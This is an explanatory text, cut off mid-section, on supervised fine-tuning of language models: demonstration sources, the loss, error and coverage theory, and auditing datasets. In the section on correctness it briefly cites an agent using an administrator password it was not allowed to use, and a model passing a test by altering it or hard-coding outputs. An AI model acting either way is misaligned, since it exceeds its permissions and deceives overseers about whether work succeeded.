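# Supervised Fine-Tuning on Curated Demonstrations: Whether the Examples Are Correct and Representative

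## How a model is trained on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes how a language model behaves by training it on examples of the desired behaviour. A developer starts with a model that already produces fluent text, collects prompts paired with the responses it should give, and adjusts the model to make those responses more probable. Each pair of prompt and response is called a demonstration. The response may be a single answer or a trajectory, which records what an agent observed, which tools it called, what they returned and what it did next. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists SFT as one of three methods of post-training, the work that makes a raw text predictor useful. The other two are training on human preferences and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

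The raw predictor comes from pretraining, in which a developer trains a model on a very large and varied body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a foundation that developers then adapt to particular uses. But continuing a web page is a different task from answering a person. A pretrained model that receives a question may well produce more questions, since many web pages contain lists of them.

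### From prompts to a trained model

The usual historical example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes building it in several stages, starting with SFT.

Customers of GPT-3 rarely wrote plain instructions, so OpenAI asked contractors to write the first prompts. These were arbitrary tasks, tasks with a few worked examples, and tasks based on the uses people had named when they applied for access. Once an early model was running, OpenAI also collected prompts that customers submitted through the model's web interface. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening, took at most 200 from any one user, filtered out personal information, and put no user's prompts in both the training and test sets.

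About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI found through Upwork and Scale AI, then wrote the responses by hand. OpenAI told them to infer what the user meant and to skip a prompt if its task was very unclear. Much of the selection happened before anyone wrote a response, when OpenAI chose the writers. Applicants took a screening test that included writing responses to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7. Later pipelines tend to produce many candidate responses and select among them afterwards.

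The training set held only 12,725 prompts, 11,295 from contractors and 1,430 from customers. It contained fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because the team made several training examples from a single contractor's instruction by swapping the worked examples that went with it.

Training ran through the set 16 times. After the first pass, the model began to overfit and its fit to held-out demonstrations got worse, but further passes still improved its ratings from human judges. The team therefore chose the final version by its score from a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two responses a labeler would prefer. The training objective measures how well the model predicts one contractor's exact words. Because a prompt can have many good answers, the model may get worse at that prediction while its answers improve.

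For the evaluation, labelers compared outputs on prompts from customers who did not appear in the training data. They preferred the fine-tuned model's outputs to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt.

### The loss

Training reduces a single number, the loss. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model gives each token of the response a probability, based on the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the demonstration. The loss for the demonstration is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

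Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their losses are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, which add up to about 1.02. The model's probability for the whole response is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the negative logarithm of 0.36 is also about 1.02, so lowering the loss is the same as making the whole demonstration more probable. The first token contributes most to the loss, and training adjusts the model most strongly to raise that token's probability. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing.

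The loss depends only on the probability the model gave each token, not on whether the token is correct. If the third token were a wrong digit that the model had given a probability of 0.01, its loss would be 4.605, about five times the combined loss of the other two. An error that the pretrained model would not have made therefore has more influence on training, per token, than correct text that it would have produced anyway.

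Developers usually leave prompt tokens out of the sum. The model is meant to answer users, so there is little point in training it to write like them, with their misspellings and sometimes harmful requests. Prompts can also be much longer than responses. In the contractor-written part of the InstructGPT data, prompts averaged 437 tokens and responses 38, so prompt tokens would have made up about nine-tenths of the terms in a loss over all tokens. The same reasoning applies to tool outputs in a trajectory, since they come from the environment and the model will never have to write them.

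### Who writes the demonstrations

Demonstrations can come from people, from another model, or from the model being trained. A model that writes responses for another to train on is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. In rejection sampling, a developer samples many responses from the student, or from an earlier version of it, and keeps only those that pass some check. Developers can also rewrite responses, for instance to add missing reasoning before a good answer.

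Practice has moved a long way from the first of these towards the others, partly because some demonstrations are now much longer. Half of the responses that OpenAI's contractors wrote to their own prompts were 18 tokens long or shorter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes tool-use tasks in which an agent's conversation with a simulated user averaged around 13 turns and 30 tool calls. Writing thousands of these conversations by hand, with plausible tool results, would be slow and expensive.

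Reflection's open-weight model Beam is a current example of training on a mixture of demonstrations from several sources. Reflection trained two specialist models from the same starting point, one for agentic work such as programming and one for conduct towards users, and later merged them. The first learned from trajectories produced by an earlier version of Beam and filtered for correctness and quality. The second took about 58% of its demonstrations from these filtered trajectories. For questions about long documents, the team sampled several answers from an open-weights model and kept the best one if it scored high enough. Other traces came from public collections, and the team added reasoning where it was missing. People wrote some of the demonstrations about Beam's identity, but the full identity set, which also included synthetic traces, made up 0.48% of the mixture by number of examples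 and 0.01% by tokens.

Cost was one reason to use the model's own output. Another was that Reflection wanted Beam to admit when it did not know a fact, and the right demonstration for that depends on what Beam itself knows. A human expert or a stronger teacher model might answer correctly where Beam could only guess, and training on those answers would teach Beam to assert things it did not know. So the team took an earlier checkpoint, already trained to abstain, and asked it each question 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. If every answer was either wrong or an abstention, and most were abstentions, the team used an abstention as the demonstration. If most answers were correct and the rest were abstentions, they used a correct answer.

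People are still involved, but more often as judges and prompt writers. Reflection started its synthetic conversations with real users' queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Contractors read users' requests to ChatGPT and score its answers from 1 to 7, according to *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai that relays reporting by 404 Media.

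### What it means for a demonstration to be right

"Correct" covers several different properties, and a demonstration can have one without the others.

Outcome correctness means that the final answer or end state is right, as when a response gives 408 for 17 × 24. Process correctness means that each step is valid and permitted. A trace that computes 17 × 20 as 350 and 17 × 4 as 58 reaches 408 without process correctness, because the two errors cancel. Permission matters mostly for agents. For example, an agent might repair a customer's booking correctly but do it with an administrator's password that it found in a file and that nobody allowed it to use.

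Developers like outcome checks because a program can often run them, but a model can pass a check without achieving the intended outcome. The Reflection Team note that a model may pass a software test by altering the test or hard-coding the expected output, even though the program still does not work.

Normative correctness means that the demonstrated behaviour is what the developer wants, whether or not the question has a factual answer. When labelers produced training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user, even if a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues say is what they really cared about. A full answer to a dangerous question was therefore a good demonstration under the first instructions and a bad output under the second. The team chose the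 training instructions because teaching refusals would have required deciding how much risk each application could bear, and might have led the model to refuse innocent requests. This kind of correctness cannot be checked against an answer key, and reasonable judges differ over it. The training labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

### Coverage

Demonstrations can all be correct and still train a model poorly if they leave out most of the situations it will encounter. Coverage is the extent to which demonstrations include the kinds of prompt, response and state that matter in use.

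Coverage of prompts means how well the training prompts match what people ask. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, and compared the results with a model trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred the FLAN model's output to the small-data model's in 29.8% of comparisons, and the T0 model's in 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues point to the mix of tasks as an explanation. Public collections favour classification and question answering, which are easy to score, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the datasets also differ in who wrote the responses and in what style, but it does show that seventy times as many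 examples can fail to make up for such differences.

Coverage of responses is the range of behaviour that the demonstrations show. If every factual question in the set is paired with a confident answer, the model gets no examples of abstaining, even if every answer is accurate. Reflection's demonstrations on this point were 66% abstentions and 33% correct answers, to include both kinds of response. A set can also be too narrow if its responses all have the same length or tone when several would be suitable.

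States are harder to cover. A state is everything in front of the model when it must act, including the conversation so far, the current files, and the error message from the last command. In the loss, each token's probability depends on the earlier tokens of the demonstration, so during training the model always continues from the demonstrator's steps, whereas in use it continues from its own. Trajectories from an agent that never mistypes a command contain no example of what to do after mistyping one. This gap matters more in longer interactions, so Reflection generated conversations of up to 32 turns with a simulated user.

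### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning usually follows SFT. The developer supplies a prompt and a way of scoring responses, rather than text to imitate. The model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. For InstructGPT, the score came from the reward model, which OpenAI had trained on labelers' rankings of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Labelers preferred the output of the model trained with reinforcement learning to that of the SFT model 73.4% of the time.

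The methods overlap. Rejection sampling also starts from the model's own responses and a score, and Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning algorithms in his account of modern post-training, where developers repeatedly generate and score new responses. But rejection sampling discards the failed responses, so the model doesn't learn from them.

In Beam's case the proportions are lopsided. SFT was a short phase that taught response formats and tool-call syntax and seeded ways of reasoning; reinforcement learning then ran for four weeks and produced over 100 million attempts at tasks. It might seem that the demonstrations hardly matter by the end. The Reflection Team give a reason to think otherwise, with an approximate equation for how a behaviour spreads or dies out:

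dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, L is the behaviour's log-odds, g is how many standard deviations its reward is above that of the alternatives, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. When half of the responses show the behaviour, π(1 − π) is 0.25. When one in a hundred does, it is about 0.01, so the push is about 25 times weaker. When none do, there is no push, because reinforcement learning cannot reward a behaviour the model never produces, so the team put abstentions into the demonstrations first. When g is near zero, the behaviour stays about as common as it was after SFT.

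The team report that the equation, with its constant fitted on one run, predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. These are a developer's results on its own model. They also show that reinforcement learning can greatly change how often a behaviour occurs, from a starting point set by the demonstrations.

Anyone who assembles a set of demonstrations has to check whether the examples are correct and whether they are representative. A correct example has the right outcome, reaches it by the right steps, and meets the standard the developer actually holds. A representative set shows the wanted behaviour in the situations where the model will need it. The training loss can't be used to check either property, because it falls just as readily on a bad set as on a good one. Some errors may also do more harm than others, since a model may learn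 very different things from a slip in a worked sum and from dangerous medical advice.

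## What theory predicts about errors and gaps in the examples

The training loss is lowest when the model does what the demonstrators did, errors included, in the same proportions.

### One question, ten demonstrations

Suppose ten demonstrations answer the same question, nine with the right answer and one with a particular wrong answer. Let p be the probability the model gives to the right answer, and let the rest go to the wrong one. The average loss is

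L(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest when 0.9/p = 0.1/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9 and a loss of 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A more accurate model, with p = 0.99, would have a higher average loss of 0.470, because the single wrong demonstration would have a loss of 4.605. Further training on these ten examples would make that model less accurate.

How often the trained model errs also depends on how the developer picks responses from it. Sampling at the model's own probabilities gives the wrong answer one time in ten, while always taking the most likely answer never does. A setting called temperature allows for options between these two. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the right answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.988.

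Now suppose six of the ten demonstrations give the same wrong answer. The loss is lowest at p = 0.4, so sampling gives the wrong answer six times in ten. Choosing the most likely answer now gives the wrong one every time, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers the right answer's probability to 0.31. But if the six wrong demonstrations all give different answers, each of those gets a probability of 0.1 while the right answer gets 0.4, so the most likely answer is always right even though most of the demonstrations are wrong.

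Random errors scatter, so they rarely outvote the right answer. Systematic errors repeat. They can also concentrate on one kind of prompt, which matters because the model learns a separate distribution for each prompt it can tell apart. Take 1,000 demonstrations of which 100 are wrong. If the errors are spread thinly over all subjects, the likeliest answer may be right everywhere. If they are all the same mistake about inheritance tax, and the set has no correct examples on that subject, the model learns the mistake there with near certainty and no temperature setting removes it. Both sets have an error rate of 10%. (Later experiments measure how much wrong data it takes to change a real model.)

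The calculation assumes many demonstrations of each question and a model trained to the lowest possible loss. The first assumption fails in real fine-tuning sets, where most prompts appear only once. A network that could fit each prompt separately would reach its lowest loss by giving the one recorded response a probability of 1, even if that response was wrong. Scattered errors cancel only if the model pools similar prompts instead of memorising each one, and repeated passes through the data, such as the 16 used for InstructGPT, make memorising easier. The second assumption also fails, because a pretrained model starts with its own probabilities and a short run of training moves them only part of the way towards those in the demonstrations. The model may therefore keep giving a right answer that the demonstrations contradict.

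### When a student can beat its demonstrators

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when a model can outperform everyone whose data it learned from. In their setting, an expert picked at random from a group answers each prompt in the training data. The model with the lowest loss then assigns each answer the average of the probabilities the experts give it. If the model samples at those probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. It can beat the best expert when it samples at a low temperature, because its choice is then close to a majority vote of the experts.

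They prove that this works for a single expert who answers correctly but sometimes picks at random, and for a group whose members each know one part of a subject and guess on the rest. Suppose three such experts take a test of four-option questions, divided equally among their specialities. Each expert knows the answers to a third of the questions and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, for a score of one half. Averaged across the three experts, the right option on any question has a probability of (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = 0.5, and each wrong option has a probability of 0.167. A student that learns these averages and always picks the most likely option gets every question right.

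The experts have to guess independently, though. If the two experts who don't know an answer share a misconception and choose the same wrong option, that option gets a probability of 0.667 and the right one gets 0.333. The student then gets every question wrong, although each expert still gets a third of them right.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games from a public collection of about a billion. For each model, they excluded players above a chosen rating. Models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500 when sampled at a temperature of 0.001. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came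 from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the lower temperature helped the model avoid occasional blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because those players' choices were less varied, and they did find less variety in positions common enough to compare. They argue that a player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. If so, the 1500 players' remaining errors are mostly ones they share, and a vote cannot remove them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later distinguished this kind of denoising from skill selection and skill generalisation, and found in a simulation with artificial experts that several forms of diversity in the data help.

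The proofs assume unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and test prompts that the training data also covers. None of these assumptions holds in fine-tuning. The proofs also assume varied experts, which is less realistic than it used to be because developers now take many demonstrations from one teacher model. If that model makes an error on a certain kind of question, it will probably make the same error each time. A long response also involves many choices, so taking the most likely token at each step is not the same as voting among complete answers. Zhang and colleagues say that the effect removes errors but is not evidence that a model can find solutions that its experts could not.

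### How mistakes compound in a trajectory

Even a small mistake during a trajectory can take the model into a state that no demonstration covers. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that, as a result, the total error can grow with the square of the trajectory's length.

Let a task have T steps, and let each wrong step cost 1. Let e be the chance that the model departs from the expert's action in a state taken from the expert's own trajectories. The demonstrations give no information about other states, so assume the worst about them: after the first mistake, every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1. If the chance of a mistake is e at every step, the expected cost is at most

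e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

which is about half of eT².

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, this comes to 50.5 expected wrong steps. That is too high, because a trajectory can have only one first mistake. The exact figure under the same assumptions is 37. If mistakes did not affect later steps, it would be 1. For a task of 10 steps, the exact figure is only 0.53, so a task ten times as long has about 70 times as many expected wrong steps.

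Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the limit on lost steps as eT², where e is the average error rate on the expert's states and T is the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the limit is 100. It is this high because e is an average over the whole trajectory, so the errors can all fall at the start. A model could match the expert in 99 of the expert's 100 states and always fail in the first. Its average error would still be 0.01, but it would lose all 100 steps. An agent that copies 99% of the expert's actions therefore has no guarantee of getting any step right in a task of this length.

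For a language model, the assumption that is most clearly wrong is that it can't recover from a mistake. An agent that mistypes a file path gets an error message and can type the path again, and its pretraining text probably included many people doing that. Ross and colleagues give a second bound that allows for recovery. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most ueT. With u = 5, the example gives 5 wrong steps instead of 100. However, u is very large for some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file. In this second bound, e is also the error rate in the states that the model itself reaches, which a developer can't measure from the demonstrations.

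### DAgger: corrections in the learner's own states

That second bound suggests a remedy, which is to collect demonstrations in the states the model reaches. Ross and colleagues' algorithm for this is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first model on the recordings.
2. Let the model do the task, and save every state it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
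4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new model on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep whichever model did best on a validation test.

In an optional variant, the expert takes some of the actions in step 2, so that the weak early models don't fill the dataset with states that a better model would never enter.

DAgger's guarantee depends on e, the error rate of the best single model one could have trained on all the collected states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of DAgger's models has a total task loss that exceeds the expert's by at most ueT plus a constant. This bound grows linearly with T as long as u stays small.

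Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track floating in space. A linear controller learned to steer from the game image by copying a person's demonstrations. Training on more of the person's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, using one lap per round, the kart had stopped falling off by the fifteenth round. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the controller trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its play contained no example of standing right next to one.

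DAgger needs an expert who can take over a task after someone else has made mistakes in it. This is hard for a person, who must read through an agent's long session, though a teacher model could do it more cheaply. The proof also requires a loss with mathematical properties that neural networks generally lack, so its guarantee is only a guide for language models. Rejection sampling from the student can partly substitute for DAgger, because the trajectories pass through states the student reaches. But it keeps only trajectories that pass the check, so the training set includes recoveries from mistakes only where the student already managed to recover. Later experiments test demonstrations of recovery directly.

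### When the quadratic penalty disappears

For over a decade after this work, researchers generally took the quadratic penalty to be the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under some conditions the fault lay in the analysis. Behavior cloning is the robotics term for training on recorded expert actions, and they studied it with the loss that SFT uses. With high probability, the expected shortfall from the expert's score is at most

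8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward, N is the number of policies the model could represent (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), n is the number of trajectories, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails.

The length T does not appear in this formula. If every step can earn 1 point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

The SFT loss adds up the log-probabilities over a trajectory, so minimising it limits the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in it. If 1% of 100-step trajectories contain a departure, the expected loss is at most 1 step per trajectory, even if a departure ruins all 100 steps. An error rate of 1% at each step is much worse, because 63% of trajectories then contain a departure. The earlier arithmetic still holds for a given error rate per step, but Foster and colleagues add that, with a fixed number of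 trajectories, this rate falls as the trajectories get longer, so the chance of any departure need not rise.

The result needs four things: an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, a set of representable policies that includes the expert's, an ln N that doesn't grow with T, and enough trajectories. A language model meets the third condition fairly well, because the same parameters produce every token. If each step had its own parameters, ln N would grow with T and the quadratic penalty would return.

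The first condition usually fails, because people phrase things differently from one day to the next, and a teacher model sampled at an ordinary temperature varies too. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert chooses partly at random and there are rewards at every step, the number of trajectories needed can grow as T², even with only two candidate policies and an expert who corrects the learner as it goes. Growth is linear again if no single action changes the expected total reward by much.

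A student cannot always represent what the expert does. The Mario planner could read the game's internal state, while the controller saw only the image, and a human expert may answer from knowledge that the student lacks. When even the best available policy makes some error per step, the quadratic penalty can apply to that remaining error. In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the student the same network design as the expert, so it could represent what the expert did. The student's shortfall did not grow noticeably with length on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex network.

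A network with a billion 32-bit parameters has ln N of about 22 billion, so the formula would require about 177 billion demonstrations before it guaranteed anything. Developers get useful results from thousands, so pretraining must greatly narrow the choice of policies, which ln N does not reflect. The result is therefore better evidence about how error depends on length than about how many demonstrations to collect.

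### Two rules that fit every demonstration

Even a model that matches the expert in every demonstrated state may have learned the wrong rule. Suppose a shop trains an agent to handle refunds, and in every demonstration the item is either faulty and cheap or working and expensive.

| Item | In the demonstrations? | Rule A: refund faulty items | Rule B: refund items under £50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, £20 | Yes | Refund | Refund |
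| Working, £80 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Faulty, £80 | No | Refund | Refuse |
| Working, £20 | No | Refuse | Refund |

Let D be the set of demonstrated prompts, and let f and g be two rules that assign a response to each prompt. The demonstrations underspecify the behaviour if f and g both give the demonstrated response to every prompt in D, but f(x) ≠ g(x) for some prompt x that the model will receive in use. A model that follows f then has the same loss on D as a model that follows g. Such a set of demonstrations is not representative, even if every demonstration in it is correct.

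Something other than the data has to settle which rule the model ends up with. One can write this as an equation about the odds, using Bayes' rule:

odds of A to B after training = odds before training × (probability of the data under A ÷ probability of the data under B)

The fraction is 1 for the two kinds of item already demonstrated, and it stays at 1 after ten thousand more examples of the same kinds. If someone using either rule follows it 99% of the time, a single refund for a faulty £80 item changes the fraction to 0.99/0.01, or 99 to 1 in favour of rule A. A developer adding examples to a set therefore gains most from cases on which plausible rules disagree.

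Gradient training doesn't carry out this calculation exactly, and a network can end up with a blend of rules. In the equation, the pretraining prior is the odds before fine-tuning. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about refunds, so the model would probably favor rule A even without the demonstrations. This prior makes underspecification less dangerous when the developer wants the usual behavior, but more dangerous when the developer wants something unusual and the demonstrations don't show the difference.

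### Causal confusion

An agent's own actions can produce the cases on which two rules disagree. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a good driver, the light is on in nearly every frame in which the driver is braking, so a model that sees the dashboard can reach a low loss with the rule "brake when the light is on". On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model never brakes. A model trained with the dashboard covered has less information but drives well, because it has to learn to brake when a pedestrian is in front of the car.

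The formal account distinguishes two probabilities. In the recordings, p(brake | light on) is high. A driving agent needs p(brake | do(light on)), the probability that the driver would brake if someone switched the light on by hand. Switching it on doesn't make braking more likely, because the light doesn't influence the driver. The two probabilities differ because the driver's decision to brake a moment earlier causes both the light and the continued braking. Distinguishing causes from effects generally requires an intervention, so recordings alone aren't enough.

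de Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem by adding the previous action to the inputs of standard control tasks and Atari games. In the games, they printed it as a small number in a corner of the screen. Models with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the extra input gave a *lower* loss on held-out demonstrations and a worse score in play.

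They also cite another group's results from driving in the video game GTA V. A model that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out data better than one that did not (perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it had more collisions when driving (6.49 against 3.38). Held-out demonstrations fail as a test here because they contain the same misleading correlation. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern of low supervised loss but poor performance in use.

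"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes a remedy that, like DAgger, uses new evidence from the task. The method trains one network to act on any subset of its inputs. It then finds the right subset either by running the network with different subsets and scoring the results, or by asking the expert about states where the subsets lead to different actions. The paper reports that this takes far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger.

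These networks were small and trained from scratch, so a pretrained model may be less easily misled. But *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the previous action as a common misleading cue, and a language model always has its previous actions in its context. If an expert's trajectories contain long runs of the same tool call, an agent can lower its loss by repeating its last call, and may then keep repeating it after an expert would have stopped.

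### Prompts with many right answers

So far each prompt has had one right response, but most requests to a language model have many. Suppose the demonstrators use ten right answers to a question equally often. Every demonstration is right, but the lowest possible loss is ln 10 = 2.303, about seven times the 0.325 in the earlier example, where one in ten demonstrations was wrong. A model that always gave the same one of the ten answers would satisfy every user but have a very high loss.

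Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, take this as a reason to doubt that training should aim to match the demonstrators. Theories such as Foster and colleagues' assume that the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a manageable set of possibilities, whereas Joshi and colleagues assume this only of the rule that decides which answers are correct. Their assumption is weaker when the demonstrations are all correct, because even under a simple rule, a demonstrator can choose among correct answers in arbitrarily complicated ways.

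Under this weaker assumption, minimising the SFT loss can fail. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and the true rule is either "only 0 is right" or "both are right". If only 0 is right, the demonstrations contain only 0s. These also fit the second rule, and a model that follows that rule may answer 1 to any prompt it hasn't seen. It has the lowest possible loss on the demonstrations, but with enough unseen prompts its accuracy can be close to zero. This is another case of underspecification, because the demonstrations don't determine which answers are acceptable.

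They also consider a model that must spread its probability evenly over the answers it treats as correct. In a case with the same structure as theirs, the true rule accepts 11 answers and a rival rule accepts 10. The two rules share only one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The rival rule assigns each demonstration a probability of 1/10, while the true rule assigns it 1/11, so the rival has the lower loss however many demonstrations there are. The trained model therefore learns the rival rule and is right one time in ten, because only one of that rule's ten answers is correct.

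The proposed learner keeps a weight for each candidate rule, starting at 1. For each prompt, it gives the answer accepted by the rules with the most total weight, then sees a correct demonstration. A rule's weight drops to zero if the rule rejects the demonstration, and doubles if the rule accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer. Because the learner always picks the answer with the most weight, these changes never increase the total weight. Each mistake doubles the true rule's weight, which can't exceed the starting total, so the number of mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. With 1,000 candidate rules, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, even though it is never told which answers were wrong. In the example with 0 and 1, it answers 0 from the start because both rules accept 0.

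Neither failure shows that ordinary SFT goes wrong this way. The first depends on training happening to settle on a bad policy among several with equal loss, and a real network that has seen only 0s would most likely keep answering 0. The second depends on an even spread that language models don't have to maintain. The proposed learner needs a list of candidate rules that includes the true one, and nobody can keep a separate weight for every rule a large network could express. Its guarantee of few mistakes also assumes that every demonstration is correct, though a more general version of the method tolerates imperfect demonstrators but needs more data.

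When a prompt asks for a sum with a known answer or a program with tests, the developer can check candidate demonstrations against that answer or those tests before training. For most other prompts, a person or a model judge has to decide what counts as correct.

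## Checking demonstrations before training

An evaluator can inspect a set of demonstrations before anyone spends money on training. The main questions, and the usual ways of answering them, are these:

| Question | Usual ways to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer or end state right? | Answer keys, software tests, experts |
| Is each step valid and permitted? | Reading the whole trajectory, rule-checking programs, model judges |
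| Is this the behaviour the developer wants? | Several reviewers with written guidelines |
| How many bad examples remain? | A random sample |
| Do the examples match what users will ask? | Task categories, logs of real use |
| Do they include rare situations? | Searches for named situations, extra samples from small groups |
| Whose language and judgement do they represent? | Records of who wrote and reviewed them |

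### How much a random sample can show

Few teams can afford to have experts read every example, so they read some at random. Let p be the share of bad examples in a large set. The chance that n random examples include no bad one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A reviewer who checks 300 random examples and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A set of 10,000 could still contain about 100 bad examples. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 examples without finding an error. If the reviewer finds one error among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

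*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, used this bound. A model not used to build the data checked all 1,533 rows and flagged 443. People then read 119 of the unflagged rows and found no defective reference answers. If those 119 were a random sample, the defect rate among unflagged rows is below about 2.5%, so up to 27 of the roughly 1,090 could still be defective.

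The bound assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, finding none in 300 examples gives a bound no better than 1.4%. The bound also covers only the kinds of error the reviewer looks for. In the audit of *DeskForge* (2026), a dataset for training agents to operate desktop software, the reviewer first checked whether the labels on screen elements were right. A second check, for elements that nobody had labelled, found 30 on 29 screens from the first check.

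An overall error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or concentrated on one subject, as in the inheritance tax example. *DeskForge* therefore sampled 180 instructions at random from 206,281 and another 120 from selected groups, and reported the two samples separately. The extra examples help to assess small groups, but mixing them into the random sample would distort the overall rate.

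### Reviewers and automatic verifiers

To find out how far they can trust reviewers' verdicts, developers usually have several people judge the same examples. Raw agreement can mislead, though. Two reviewers who each pass 90% of examples at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

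If these two reviewers agreed on 95% of examples, kappa would be 0.72. The annotators of *MathDebugger* (2025), a collection of synthetic maths problems, reached a kappa of 0.87 when judging whether answers to simple problems were correct and 0.76 on challenging ones. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers would give a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement were 50%. Low agreement about conduct may mean that the guidelines are vague or that the reviewers want different things from the model, and hiring more reviewers solves neither problem.

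Reviewers can also agree on a wrong annotation. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes using a language model to help re-check 100 annotations about conference papers. All had passed human quality control, but 26% were wrong, often because people had overlooked a detail.

A program can check every example, but only against the answers or rules that someone gave it. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the instances its reviewers checked from two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. These were evaluation data, and correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 percentage points. A developer who used answers with this many errors for rejection sampling would discard many correct responses and keep some wrong ones. The rule for matching responses to answers can also fail. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*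 (2026), an agent's run matched all five expected actions but failed the test because the reference answer was wrong and the test looked for a particular string of text.

Rule checkers for agents make similar mistakes. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses a program, compiled from a written security policy, that allows or refuses each tool call. Of 570 successful training trajectories, 71 contained a call that the program would refuse, but in 26 of those the user had asked for the refused action. Filtering with this checker would therefore remove good examples of the actions that need the most care. Yu recommends running the successful trajectories through the checker before training and looking at every refused action that the user had requested, which takes little effort.

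### Why a right outcome is not enough

In *AutoMaster*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of trajectories in which the same teacher model did the same task twice. The second time, the teacher had extra instructions written by an AI agent that had read earlier trajectories and noted bad habits.

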